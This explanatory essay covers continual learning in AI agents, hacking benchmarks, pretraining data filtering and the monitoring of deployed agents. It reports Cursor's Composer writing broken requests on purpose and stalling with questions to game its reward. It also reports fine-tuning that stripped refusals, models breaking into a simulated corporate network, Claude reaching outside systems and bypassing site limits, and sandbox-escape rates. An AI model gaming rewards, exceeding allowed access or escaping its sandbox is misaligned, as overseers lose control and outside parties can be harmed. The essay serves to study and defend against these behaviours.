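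Cost is another obstacle. A company can serve many customers from one copy of a model because they all use the same weights. If each customer's copy learns separately, the company has to store and run a different set for each. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, the first uses will therefore probably be updates that many people share, or custom models for large firms that can afford them.

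### A new version every five hours

The coding company Cursor has done the shared kind. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how it updates Composer, its coding model, from live use:

1. Users work with the current version and generate billions of tokens of interactions.
2. Cursor's software turns their reactions into rewards, for example according to whether they keep an edit or complain about it.
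3. A training run adjusts all the model's weights.
4. The new version goes through a set of automatic tests and, if it passes, replaces the old one.

The cycle takes about five hours. Running without a break, it could produce about 1,750 versions a year. In tests with real users, the updated model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These modest gains came on top of those from the usual training.

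Cursor used the method earlier for Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, report that Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day and that each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. One model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them 28% more often. The paper's other example is an older system, not a language model, that the taxi company Lyft introduced in 2021 to match drivers to passengers. It learns from every match and brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. Lyft's engineers admitted that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and ran long trials before using it everywhere.

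Composer doesn't learn during a conversation, so a user who corrects it can't expect it to remember the correction an hour later. It learns in batches, with a test before each release. But each batch makes lasting changes to a deployed model's weights, based on what happened while the model was in use, so Composer is a continual learner in the sense that matters for safety. No outside evaluator could examine each version before the next one replaced it.

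### When experience makes an agent less safe

Live training has already taught Composer some bad habits. To open a file or run a command, the model has to write a request in a set format. Cursor at first threw away examples in which the format was wrong, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by writing broken requests on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. Later, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written, it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. The share of replies in which it edited anything fell sharply before Cursor noticed and changed the scoring.

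Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in simulated training, because real users want their problems solved. The argument is fair for cheating that users can see, but weaker when the user is happy with the result and someone else is harmed, or when the harm takes longer than five hours to appear.

Training can weaken a model's safeguards even when the new material is harmless. In 2023 researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on an ordinary collection of instructions and helpful answers, and the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from about 6% to more than 30%. Fine-tuning on ten deliberately harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, removed most of its refusals. The two-weight network would lead us to expect this, since none of the new examples trained the model to refuse anything. Mixing in examples of refusal should reduce the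 damage, but a developer has to think to include the right ones.

Agents with frozen weights can also lose their caution. In 2025, another group of researchers used the term "misevolution" for cases where an agent's own learning makes it worse, and found it in agents built on some of the best models of the time. Some agents became less likely to refuse harmful requests after building up memories of their own work. Others wrote themselves tools with security holes and kept using them. Learning from a record of past successes seems risky because the record rarely includes times when the right decision was to stop.

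Compaction can have a similar effect without teaching the agent anything. Tablan and colleagues cite an experiment in which summarising an agent's context lost 60% of the facts in it and silently dropped some of the limits on the agent's behaviour. A summary of the work so far can easily omit a rule such as "ask before deleting anything", because it is one short line among thousands.

These results come from different models and methods, so they don't give a general rate at which agents become less safe. In the cases with a clear cause, something rewarded or preserved task success but not caution. Developers can correct that, as Cursor did, once they know which habit to look for.

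### Comparing the routes

What an agent learns in context can later be trained into its weights. An agent may work something out in its context window and save it as a note, and a developer may later train the model on the best notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* points out that if developers did this every hour, the result would be hard to tell apart from a model that updates itself. A reader of the post added that public notes can end up in the weights without anyone planning it, because developers train new models on text from the web.

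A lesson becomes harder to inspect and delete as it moves from context toward the model's weights. But *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that even an intact note can become useless when the search no longer finds it among thousands of others.

| Where the learning goes | How soon it helps | How much it can hold | How long it lasts | Can people read it? | Can people undo it? |
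|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | At once | Up to one or two million tokens in several models | Until the session ends or compaction drops it | Yes | Yes, by starting a new session |
| Notes, documents and skill files | From the next search or session | Almost unlimited, but searching gets harder | Until someone deletes or rewrites it | Yes, unless the notes are very dense | Yes, one entry at a time |
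| Memory network that updates while reading | Within the session | Limited by the size of the network | Until a reset | No | Yes, by resetting it |
| Added weights, as in LoRA | After a training run | Enough for small changes in skill | Until someone removes them | No | Yes, by removing all of them |
| All the model's weights | After a training run, about five hours at Cursor | A great deal, but it can displace old skills | Until later training overwrites it | No | Only by returning to an earlier version |

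## Tests that vary the model or the information

Researchers can compare the two possible bottlenecks by keeping a model fixed and changing what they tell it, or by keeping a task fixed and changing the model. Most such tests involve hacking, partly because a computer can check whether an attack worked.

### The same model with and without a description

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues collected 15 known security flaws and gave an agent five tries at each. Running on GPT-4, the agent exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) when given the public description of each flaw, and one (7%) without the descriptions. Nine other models exploited none even with the descriptions, so the researchers didn't test those models without descriptions.

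These results nearly fill a real version of the earlier table of invented numbers:

| | Without the description | With the description |
|---|---|---|
| Nine weaker models | Not tested, presumably 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 87% |

The combination of model and information matters even more here than in the invented table. The descriptions did not help the weaker models, and GPT-4 could do almost nothing without them.

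GPT-4 had other problems besides missing information. Without descriptions, it identified the right flaw in 5 of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those. It also took about as many actions as it did with a description, though it had much more to do. Fang and colleagues suspect that its context window was part of the reason, and that better planning would help. Their whole scaffold was 91 lines of code. *xOffense* (2025) cites a later experiment in which teams of GPT-4 agents exploited up to 42% of 14 other flaws without descriptions, again with five tries. Unless those flaws were easier, a better scaffold made up for much of the missing information.

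### Hints in graded amounts

Later benchmarks vary how much information the agent receives. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,507 past flaws from 188 software projects and has four levels of information. At every level, the agent gets the source code and has to show that it can trigger the flaw. The first level supplies nothing else, the second adds a short description of the flaw, the third adds the place where the program crashed, and the fourth adds the developers' fix.

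An agent running on GPT-4.1 succeeded 3.5% of the time with the code alone. Adding the description, which gives a few words about where to look, more than doubled the success rate to 9.4%, and the agent did much better with the further hints. The typical description is 24 words long, while the typical project has about 387,000 lines of code.

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents on 40 flaws that had earned their finders a reward. No agent found and exploited a flaw unaided more than 12.5% of the time. When the agents were given the details of a flaw, their success rates ranged from 32.5% to 67.5%. The agents differed much more once they had the information, as in the invented table, where a better model gains more in the right-hand column.

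The newest of these benchmarks, *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, June 2026), tested six systems on 15 web applications and eight simulated company networks. At the lowest level of information, an agent gets only a starting address. At the highest, it also learns which pages of an application have flaws and of what type, or gets a map of the network and hints about its weaknesses. GPT-5.5 did best, and the hints still helped it a good deal.

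### Has the gap narrowed?

| Test | Model | Without hints | With hints | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4 | 7% | 87% | 13 |
| *BountyBench*, 2025 | o3, in OpenAI's Codex | 12.5% | 47.5% | 3.8 |
| *CyberGym*, 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 3.5% | 9.4% | 2.7 |
| *AgentCyberRange*, 2026, web applications | GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 33.0% | 2.1 |
| *AgentCyberRange*, 2026, company networks | GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 46.3% | 1.5 |

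The ratio falls from 13 to about 2, so the gap has probably narrowed. But the tests differ in the flaws they include, the hints they give and the number of attempts they allow, and the first includes only 15 flaws. Results from one graded test run on several generations of model would be much better evidence.

Finding flaws also no longer seems to be the hard part. Fang and colleagues concluded in 2024 that their agent was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them. OpenAI says its tests suggest that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. A description of a flaw mostly helps an agent find it, so it should help the newer model less.

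Some of these tests also understate what agents can do without hints. In *CVE-Bench* (2025), agents exploited up to 13% of a set of web flaws without descriptions and up to 25% with them. One agent did better without descriptions because it could look for easier flaws than the one described, as a real attacker can. An audit later found problems with the benchmark's original scoring, according to *CyberEvolver* (2026). When Wang and colleagues let agents look for any flaw in the current versions of 431 projects, GPT-4.1 found 7 that nobody had reported and GPT-5 found 22.

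The kind of information matters more than the size of the gap. In *CyberGym*, the agent already has the source code and could in principle work out the flaw from it. A description of the flaw saves some searching and thinking, but it isn't a local fact, like a door code, that the agent would have to find out. A better model should therefore need fewer such hints.

The company networks in *AgentCyberRange* come closer to testing the role of local facts, since an agent can't deduce where a company keeps its passwords and has to search for them. The agents searched badly. In one case they broke into a company's internal wiki but didn't search it properly for the passwords that would have taken them further. A better model would probably have found them.

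The information in a model's weights may also explain part of its score. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on a benchmark called ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Newer flaws are less likely to be in the training data. They may also be harder, because OpenAI wanted a version on which the best models couldn't get a perfect score. Wang and colleagues checked for this kind of memory in four older models and found no significant difference in performance between flaws published before and after the training data ended.

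### New models against the same network

On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published results from its hardest simulated network, Zero Energy. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the network's security, and nobody deliberately left a way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models beat the network in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

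EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with its twelfth stopped by an unrelated technical fault. Twelve successes in a row don't prove that a model always succeeds, since one that succeeds 78% of the time would do this about once in twenty attempts (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). But chance can't plausibly explain the difference from Sol's results.

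AISI gave the models only an objective. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that they formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The newer model did not have a higher success rate, but it left a defender about a third as long to notice the attack.

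This test gave each model the same environment, but the models could end up with different information. It therefore measures the gain Byrnes has in mind, in which a better model also finds out more. Here the gain was the largest possible, from 0% to 100%. The result doesn't show whether Sol would have succeeded with an Astra model's notes. It might have, since the weaker model in the banking experiment improved a lot when it had the stronger one's notes.

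A setup error by AISI complicates this. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. All three models attacked the same network, so the error alone can't explain why only Sol failed. But an agent that can reach a system can also learn from probing it. With the router set up correctly, the Astra models would have had to get that information another way, and some runs might have ended there. The results may therefore belong partly in the right-hand column of the table, where the agent already has something it needs.

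AISI also switched off the models' safeguards and some of the network's defences. The network's machines had automatic protection, but no person or AI responded to alarms, so the models could experiment uninterrupted for hours. This approach might not work against a company with a security team. In *AgentCyberRange*, where some networks had defenders or decoys, agents repeatedly set off the decoys and left warnings in the logs.

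A jump from 0% to 100% also makes the newer models look further ahead than they may be. Breaking into a network takes many steps, and a model that always gets stuck on the last one scores zero. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Sol and GPT-6 Astra on many separate challenges and finds a large but less dramatic improvement:

| Challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
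| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the labels are a rough guide at best.

All these comparisons change the whole model. OpenAI may have improved the design, the training data or both between Sol and Astra, and the scores don't show which. The results are good evidence that the model limited performance on this network, but they don't show that its design did, because the Astra models may have started out knowing more.

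### What more tokens buy

AISI has also tested the same model on the same network with more tokens. On an older simulated network, where a full attack takes 32 steps, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps completed by up to 59%. Newer models helped more. With 10 million tokens, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). With larger limits, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts.

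On shorter hacking tasks, the success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of tokens adds about the same number of percentage points. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each adds about 5.4 points. About 8% of the tasks went unsolved until the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million.

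The token count includes what an agent reads, so this isn't clear evidence that thinking harder can replace information. In the 2024 experiment, the average run used 347,000 tokens of input, mostly web pages and records of what the agent's commands had done, and the agent wrote only 1,700. (The scaffold probably sent the same pages to the model repeatedly, which inflates the first figure.) Today's models write far more reasoning than that, but an agent with ten times as many tokens can both think longer and run many more experiments, and AISI's results don't show how much each contributes.

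Results from other fields suggest that longer thinking doesn't help much by itself when an agent can't check whether it is right. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, as in programming, hacking and mathematics. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual token limit. Mathematics is a partial exception, since an agent can check a calculation without learning anything new about the outside world.

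More tokens also help newer models more than older ones, much as a good document helps a strong model more than a weak one. AISI measured hacking tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, then estimated the longest task a model can finish 80% of the time. For one recent model, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, while older models gained less.

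Tokens and models can both be measured in computing power. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computing power needs about 25 times (10^1.4) as much when it runs to do equally well. Running a model for longer can't always make up for less training, because performance eventually levels off with the better-trained model still ahead. AISI saw no levelling off on its simulated networks up to 100 million tokens.

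### Mathematics and freelance work

If information limits AI, models should do best in fields that need little of it, such as mathematics. The axioms and definitions are in textbooks, which are in the training data, and everything else follows by reasoning. In 2026, AI solved famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis.

Freelance work depends much more than mathematics on local facts, such as what a particular client likes. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real paid freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the best score in November 2026 was 41.3%, for Claude Fable 5.2. AI can solve famous problems in mathematics but still does worse than a professional on most freelance projects, which suggests that missing local information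 may be part of what limits it.

The two fields differ in several other ways, though. A model can make thousands of attempts at a proof and keep the one that a computer confirms is correct, but no program can check whether a client will like an animation. Developers can also produce and mark mathematics problems easily, so models have had much more practice at them than at using the design or video software that many freelance projects involve.

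The measures aren't comparable either. The index counts every project, while a famous proof is one success, no matter how many other problems the model failed to solve. People also choose which problems to pursue and may help along the way, as Alpöge did with the Riemann hypothesis.

The history of the index is evidence against information as the main limit. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Clients' instructions didn't improve nearly enough to explain a 16-fold increase over the next 13 months, so nearly all of it must have come from better models and scaffolds. In the comparison where Fable scored 41.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored only about 21%, which is also evidence that the model limits performance. Missing information could still explain many of the remaining failures. Letting half the agents ask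 the client questions before they start would be a simple way to test this.

### An experiment that would settle more

GPT-5.5's results on web applications fill the bottom row of the two-by-two table, with 16% on the left and 33% on the right. The Zero Energy results fill one column, with 0% at the top and 100% at the bottom. The two sets of results can't be combined in one table because they come from different tasks. *BountyBench* and *AgentCyberRange* varied both factors on the same tasks, but they compared models from about the same time and didn't separate thinking from exploring.

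A better experiment could use Zero Energy with the router fixed. Sol and the two Astra models would each start with the objective alone, a map of the network, or the complete notes from a successful run. The testers would separately set high or low limits on how much a model could reason and how many commands it could run. They would also include random facts that no model could infer, such as passwords, and record when and how each agent learned them.

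That makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations, or 432 runs with 12 runs of each. At the median costs of the two Astra models, the runs would cost between about $73,000 and $185,000, not counting the work of preparing the network. Adding models trained on filtered data would help separate the effects of design from those of knowledge in the weights.

If Sol succeeded with an Astra model's notes, it had been limited by information, and leaked notes could be as dangerous as a new model. If the Astra models still succeeded when they could run only a few dozen commands, Yudkowsky would have much better evidence that a strong reasoner needs few observations. If they succeeded only when they could run thousands, they would depend on exploration that defenders have a chance to notice.

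## Keeping hazardous knowledge out of training

If missing information can stop an agent, a developer could try to withhold that information from the start. The simplest method is pretraining data filtering, which removes dangerous text from the training data before the model is trained. How much this helps depends on whether the agent can later work out the missing knowledge, look it up or learn it from someone.

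### Screening the training text

A modern training set has hundreds of millions of documents or more, too many for people to read. Developers therefore tend to run a cheap screen over everything and a more careful one over whatever it catches. The most detailed public account is by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered out biology that is fairly harmless in itself but close to knowledge about biological weapons:

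1. A language model listed technical terms from about 24,000 papers on the subject.
2. A simple program searched every document for those terms. About 92% of documents passed and needed no further check.
3. A classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples, judged whether each remaining document was really about the hazardous subject.

A public-health notice about coughing might contain some of the listed terms, but the classifier should let it through. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training.

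All such filters make mistakes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, report that this classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. In a collection with 10,000 hazardous documents, it would catch 9,800, miss 200, and flag about 12,500 harmless ones (9,800 ÷ 0.44 − 9,800).

Researchers also can't easily predict which filter will work. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A large model given written instructions did best on AI-written test documents. But when the researchers added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model answered hazardous questions slightly more accurately than one trained without filtering.

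A small classifier on its own worked better. It cut accuracy on those questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 33%

of the model's advantage over guessing, with no significant loss on other tests. Stricter settings mainly damaged ordinary chemistry and biology. Since the unfiltered model was not much better than guessing, the experiment says little about models that know the subject well.

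Some developers still filter training data mostly for material other than hazardous knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing personal data and sexual content, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future work.

### What filtered models could and couldn't do

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in their training data. A strong filter dropped every document that the keyword screen caught, which was about 8% of the main training set and 9% of the text for the final training stage. A weaker filter used the classifier in the final stage and dropped 5% of that stage's text.

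The unfiltered model got about half the questions right on a standard multiple-choice test of the subject. The filtered models scored close to chance, and their general abilities hardly changed. EleutherAI, the research group that led the work, reports a slight loss of general knowledge with the strong filter in its blog post *Deep Ignorance*. The group was surprised that removing so much text did so little harm, and concluded that filtering too little is a more common mistake than filtering too much.

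Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, so the researchers trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of papers about the missing subject, including the papers behind the test questions. After 10,000 training steps, the models had improved but still did worse than the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

The researchers also wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract of a particular paper but not without it. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its own internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up:

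| Safeguard | From memory | With the abstract supplied | From memory, after further training on the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Close to guessing | Nearly as good as the unfiltered model | Better, but below the unfiltered model |
| Circuit breaking | Poor | Poor | As good as the unfiltered model |
| Both | Poor | Poor | Below the unfiltered model |

Neither safeguard, nor the two together, held up when the researchers trained a model further and also gave it the abstract.

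So filtering doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information that someone gives it. But finding an answer in a paragraph is much easier than learning a subject. These results don't contradict Byrnes's prediction that a model trained without any linear algebra couldn't learn it from textbooks in its context window. The filtered models still knew plenty of general biology, which would have helped them understand the abstracts.

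Filtering also seems to work on knowledge but not on inclinations. O'Brien and colleagues found that models whose developers had removed toxic and other harmful text weren't consistently harder to make harmful. They suspect this is because a model can be rude or compliant without any precise knowledge, while technical knowledge comes from a small share of documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that filtering works better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

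### Does filtering work on bigger models?

Evidence so far suggests that a few hazardous documents slipping through a filter don't teach larger models a lot, even though these models learn more from each token. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They removed either whole documents or only the medical words and phrases within them. Removing only words and phrases discards less useful text and catches stray medical sentences in documents about other subjects. Such stray text can matter, since GPT-2 picked up some basic French from scraps of French in English documents.

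The filters had more effect on larger models. At the largest size, a model trained with documents removed predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the computing power. A model trained with phrases removed did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. The phrase-filtered model scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, and one filtered model wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria".

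Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models with up to 5 billion weights. They suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which any text can teach, while larger ones gain more from text about the subject.

This trend may not continue in much larger models, which Rathi and Radford warn might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses or from a handful of search results. Leading models are already far larger than any in these experiments. Poor labeling weakens filtering even in small models. When Roland and colleagues hid the labels on half of their data, the filtered model did as well on the forbidden subjects as an unfiltered model 85% of the way through training.

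### Removing knowledge after training

Developers have to filter the data before an expensive training run, and removing another subject later means repeating the run. Unlearning is much cheaper. The developer trains the model on everything, then adjusts its weights to erase the unwanted knowledge. One leading method, RMU, pushes the model's internal activity towards random values when it processes hazardous text, and is meant to leave its activity on other text unchanged.

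Knowledge erased by unlearning is easy to restore. Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia, tried several ways of removing biology, and then retrained it on biology until it matched a model that had never lost the subject. Retraining took 13 million tokens after unlearning, 85 million after a weak filter and 92 million after a strict one. Unlearning probably leaves most of the knowledge in the weights and disrupts the model's access to it. In the tests by O'Brien and colleagues, circuit breaking lost its effect even when the further training used ordinary Wikipedia articles.

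Other methods fall between filtering and unlearning. Shilov and colleagues, and later Roland and colleagues, trained models so that hazardous text mainly changed a separate set of weights, which the developer could then delete. The resulting models resisted retraining about as well as filtered models did, and the method worked better than filtering when labels were missing. One training run can also produce several versions of a model, such as one that keeps virology knowledge for approved laboratories. Roland and colleagues got five versions from a single run, but they haven't tried this on a model as large as the leading ones.

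### Biological models trained without certain viruses

Some models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of human writing. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and the developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out many viral proteins. Public databases already label sequences by organism, which makes them easier to filter than web pages.

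In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) trained Evo 2 further on some of the missing viruses and tested it on others. After less than an hour of training on one data-centre chip, Evo 2's predictions for a species with close relatives in the new data were about as good as its predictions for familiar DNA. It did much worse on more distant relatives. In one family, even 2,000 training steps produced no significant improvement.

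This fits the distinction between general patterns and local facts. Closely related species share much of their genome, so hiding one species achieves little if a model can study the others. Hiding a larger group removes information that the model can't easily infer from the remaining data.

Nobody had an unfiltered version of Evo 2 to compare it with. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison possible for protein models by training them in five sizes, with and without viral data. Filtering made predictions about viral proteins worse and hardly affected those about other proteins. The decline in viral predictions was greater in larger models but very uneven. In one test, most of it was in a single family of viruses, and some other families were almost unaffected.

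Further training on the missing data restored nearly all the lost performance. Even for the largest model, with 3 billion weights, this cost less than $80 in computing. That model needed three to six times as much computation as one about a fifth of its size, so the cost might become an obstacle for much larger models. These tests measure how well a model predicts sequences, not how well it could help someone do harm.

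### Worlds without any trace of ours

A filtered language model still learns from most of what people have written. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, has proposed limiting what AIs know far more severely. An early version, *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*, proposes raising a community of AIs in a virtual universe where they would believe, with good reason, that they were human. The 2022 version, *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, proposes using such worlds to test designs. Developers would put brain-like agents in a sealed simulation, see whether they came to care about each other, and improve the design before building anything for the real world. The first simulations would have historical or fantasy settings with little technology.

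This could suit the kind of AI that Byrnes expects, which learns almost everything from experience. It wouldn't work for language models, because their training text is full of computers, simulations and AI companies.

The obvious objection is that intelligent inhabitants would work out that their world is simulated. Video-game players have found bugs in *Super Mario World* that let them run their own programs inside it, and a curious agent might explore its world just as thoroughly. The simulated humans in "That Alien Message" similarly find ways to exploit their makers. One reader of Cannell's work offered a counterexample based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow a few simple rules. If intelligence evolved there from a random start, it would have no evidence that anyone had built its world. But the same reader thought that a ready-made neural network placed in the grid might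 well conclude that someone had put it there.

Cannell's agents would be closer to the ready-made network, so the objection seems right about what they might suspect, but weaker about what they could do next. An agent might deduce that it has makers and guess something about them from the world they designed, but it couldn't deduce local facts such as their passwords.

A bigger problem is that the agent has to learn about our world before it can do useful work. An agent that behaved well in a simulated medieval village may stop doing so once it learns that the village was a test. Simulated worlds could therefore help developers compare designs early on, but they can't contain an agent that is doing real work.

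### Reading later what training left out

Filtering has the same problem if agents keep learning after release. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that current models can take in only a limited amount of hidden information through their context, while an agent that learns continually could absorb all of it. A company could block updates on hazardous material, but someone could still teach the agent that material in small pieces that each look harmless.

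This is probably right in the long run, but the retraining experiments suggest that it could take a while if nobody is trying to teach the agent. Suppose that a company updates its model every five hours, as Cursor does, on 5 billion tokens from users, and that one token in 10,000 concerns the missing subject. Each update then includes 500,000 relevant tokens. Reaching 300 million, which wasn't enough to close the gap in *Deep Ignorance*, would take

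300 million ÷ 500,000 × 5 hours = 3,000 hours,

or about four months. If models learned ten times as efficiently, it would take less than two weeks. A determined person with the right documents and control of the weights wouldn't have to wait at all.

### When a gap still helps

Restoring filtered knowledge takes little computing power. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. Good data is harder to get. According to O'Brien and colleagues, their retraining data and related tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and the data covers only fairly harmless material. A knowledge gap in an open-weight model is therefore most useful against people who lack both data and expertise, and only until someone publishes a retrained copy. It is less useful where the data is already public, as with most viral proteins, so Maiwald and colleagues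 suggest also controlling access to the data or the models.

Filtering also works better for some subjects than others. Roland and colleagues point out that a developer may not be able to separate a dangerous skill from a useful one if the two overlap too much. Hacking, for example, overlaps heavily with programming, and filtering can't remove the layout of a particular company's network because it was never in the training text.

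A gap in a model's knowledge gives more protection when the model stays on the company's own computers, where users can't retrain it and the company controls what it can search. EleutherAI suggests giving such a model a database of sensitive knowledge only when it is working for trusted users. When working for anyone else, the agent would have to find the missing knowledge or work it out step by step. Rathi and Radford expect that long reasoning about a forbidden subject would give automatic monitors much more evidence than a quick answer from memory.

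## Monitoring what a deployed agent reads and remembers

A developer who filters the training data still has to consider what the agent takes in afterwards. The office assistant that returned forty keyboards, for example, took in the manager's request, its own saved note about photographs, the supplier's web page, the order record and any error messages from the email program. On a bigger job, it might also search the company's files and get messages from other agents. If the company later retrains the model on data from the job, that update also counts as information intake.

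Nearly everything a deployed agent reads and remembers passes through the scaffold, so the people running the agent can record, block or label it. Weight updates are the exception, because they come from a separate training run.

### Activity logs

A log records every search, page, file and tool result, with the time of each. It lets people work out later what an agent knew and when, but it doesn't stop the agent from doing anything. A million items of 10 kilobytes each take up only 10 gigabytes, so the log is easy to store, but reading it takes much more work.

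Logs also have gaps. Anthropic gives business customers transcripts of their employees' sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. According to The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026), these transcripts omit local settings, scripts that run automatically on an employee's machine, and anything the employee does with another company's model.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of this kind across about 141,000 transcripts. During some hacking tests, a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the real internet, and Claude had gained access to outside companies' systems. The search found three such incidents, which Anthropic disclosed in July. In August, the company found a fourth incident, dating from January, in a set of transcripts the search had overlooked.

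Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. So the logs could reveal a seven-month-old incident, but only after someone knew what to look for.

### Limits on what an agent may read

The people running an agent can restrict it to a list of permitted sites and folders, or cut it off from the internet. Such limits work even against dangers nobody has thought of, because they don't depend on recognising dangerous material. But they also block useful material. Without the supplier's current page, the assistant would have relied on an outdated thirty-day return policy.

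In October 2026 Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company had found Claude submitting real forms and working around site restrictions during tests and internal use. A developer can do without live access in testing, where a copy of a website is often enough, but many customers couldn't, because they pay for an agent that can look things up.

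Agents often work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files, tools and networks they can reach, but these limits only work if the agent stays inside them. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) tested what Anthropic's models do when the sandbox has a flaw. The models got routine tasks, and something outside the sandbox, such as a file or a password, would have helped. Nobody told them to leave the sandbox or gave them permission to.

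A Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), gives more of Anthropic's figures. The share of scenarios in which a model used outside resources without good reason fell from 25.8% for Claude Mythos 5 to 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and to between 0.6% and 1.6% for the newest models. But the newest models still accessed outside resources, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. This second figure matters more for monitoring intake, because a model that opens a file has read it even if it doesn't use it.

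The researchers reduced attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68% to 96% by adding a paragraph of instructions that described the sandbox, listed what was off limits and directed the model to stop and report missing permissions. When they also added a way to report flaws and an automatic check on each command, unjustified use fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. Anthropic warns that these rates come from deliberately tempting situations and don't predict how often models would do this in real use. The instructions affect what a model is inclined to do but don't remove the flaw, so it still needs to be fixed.

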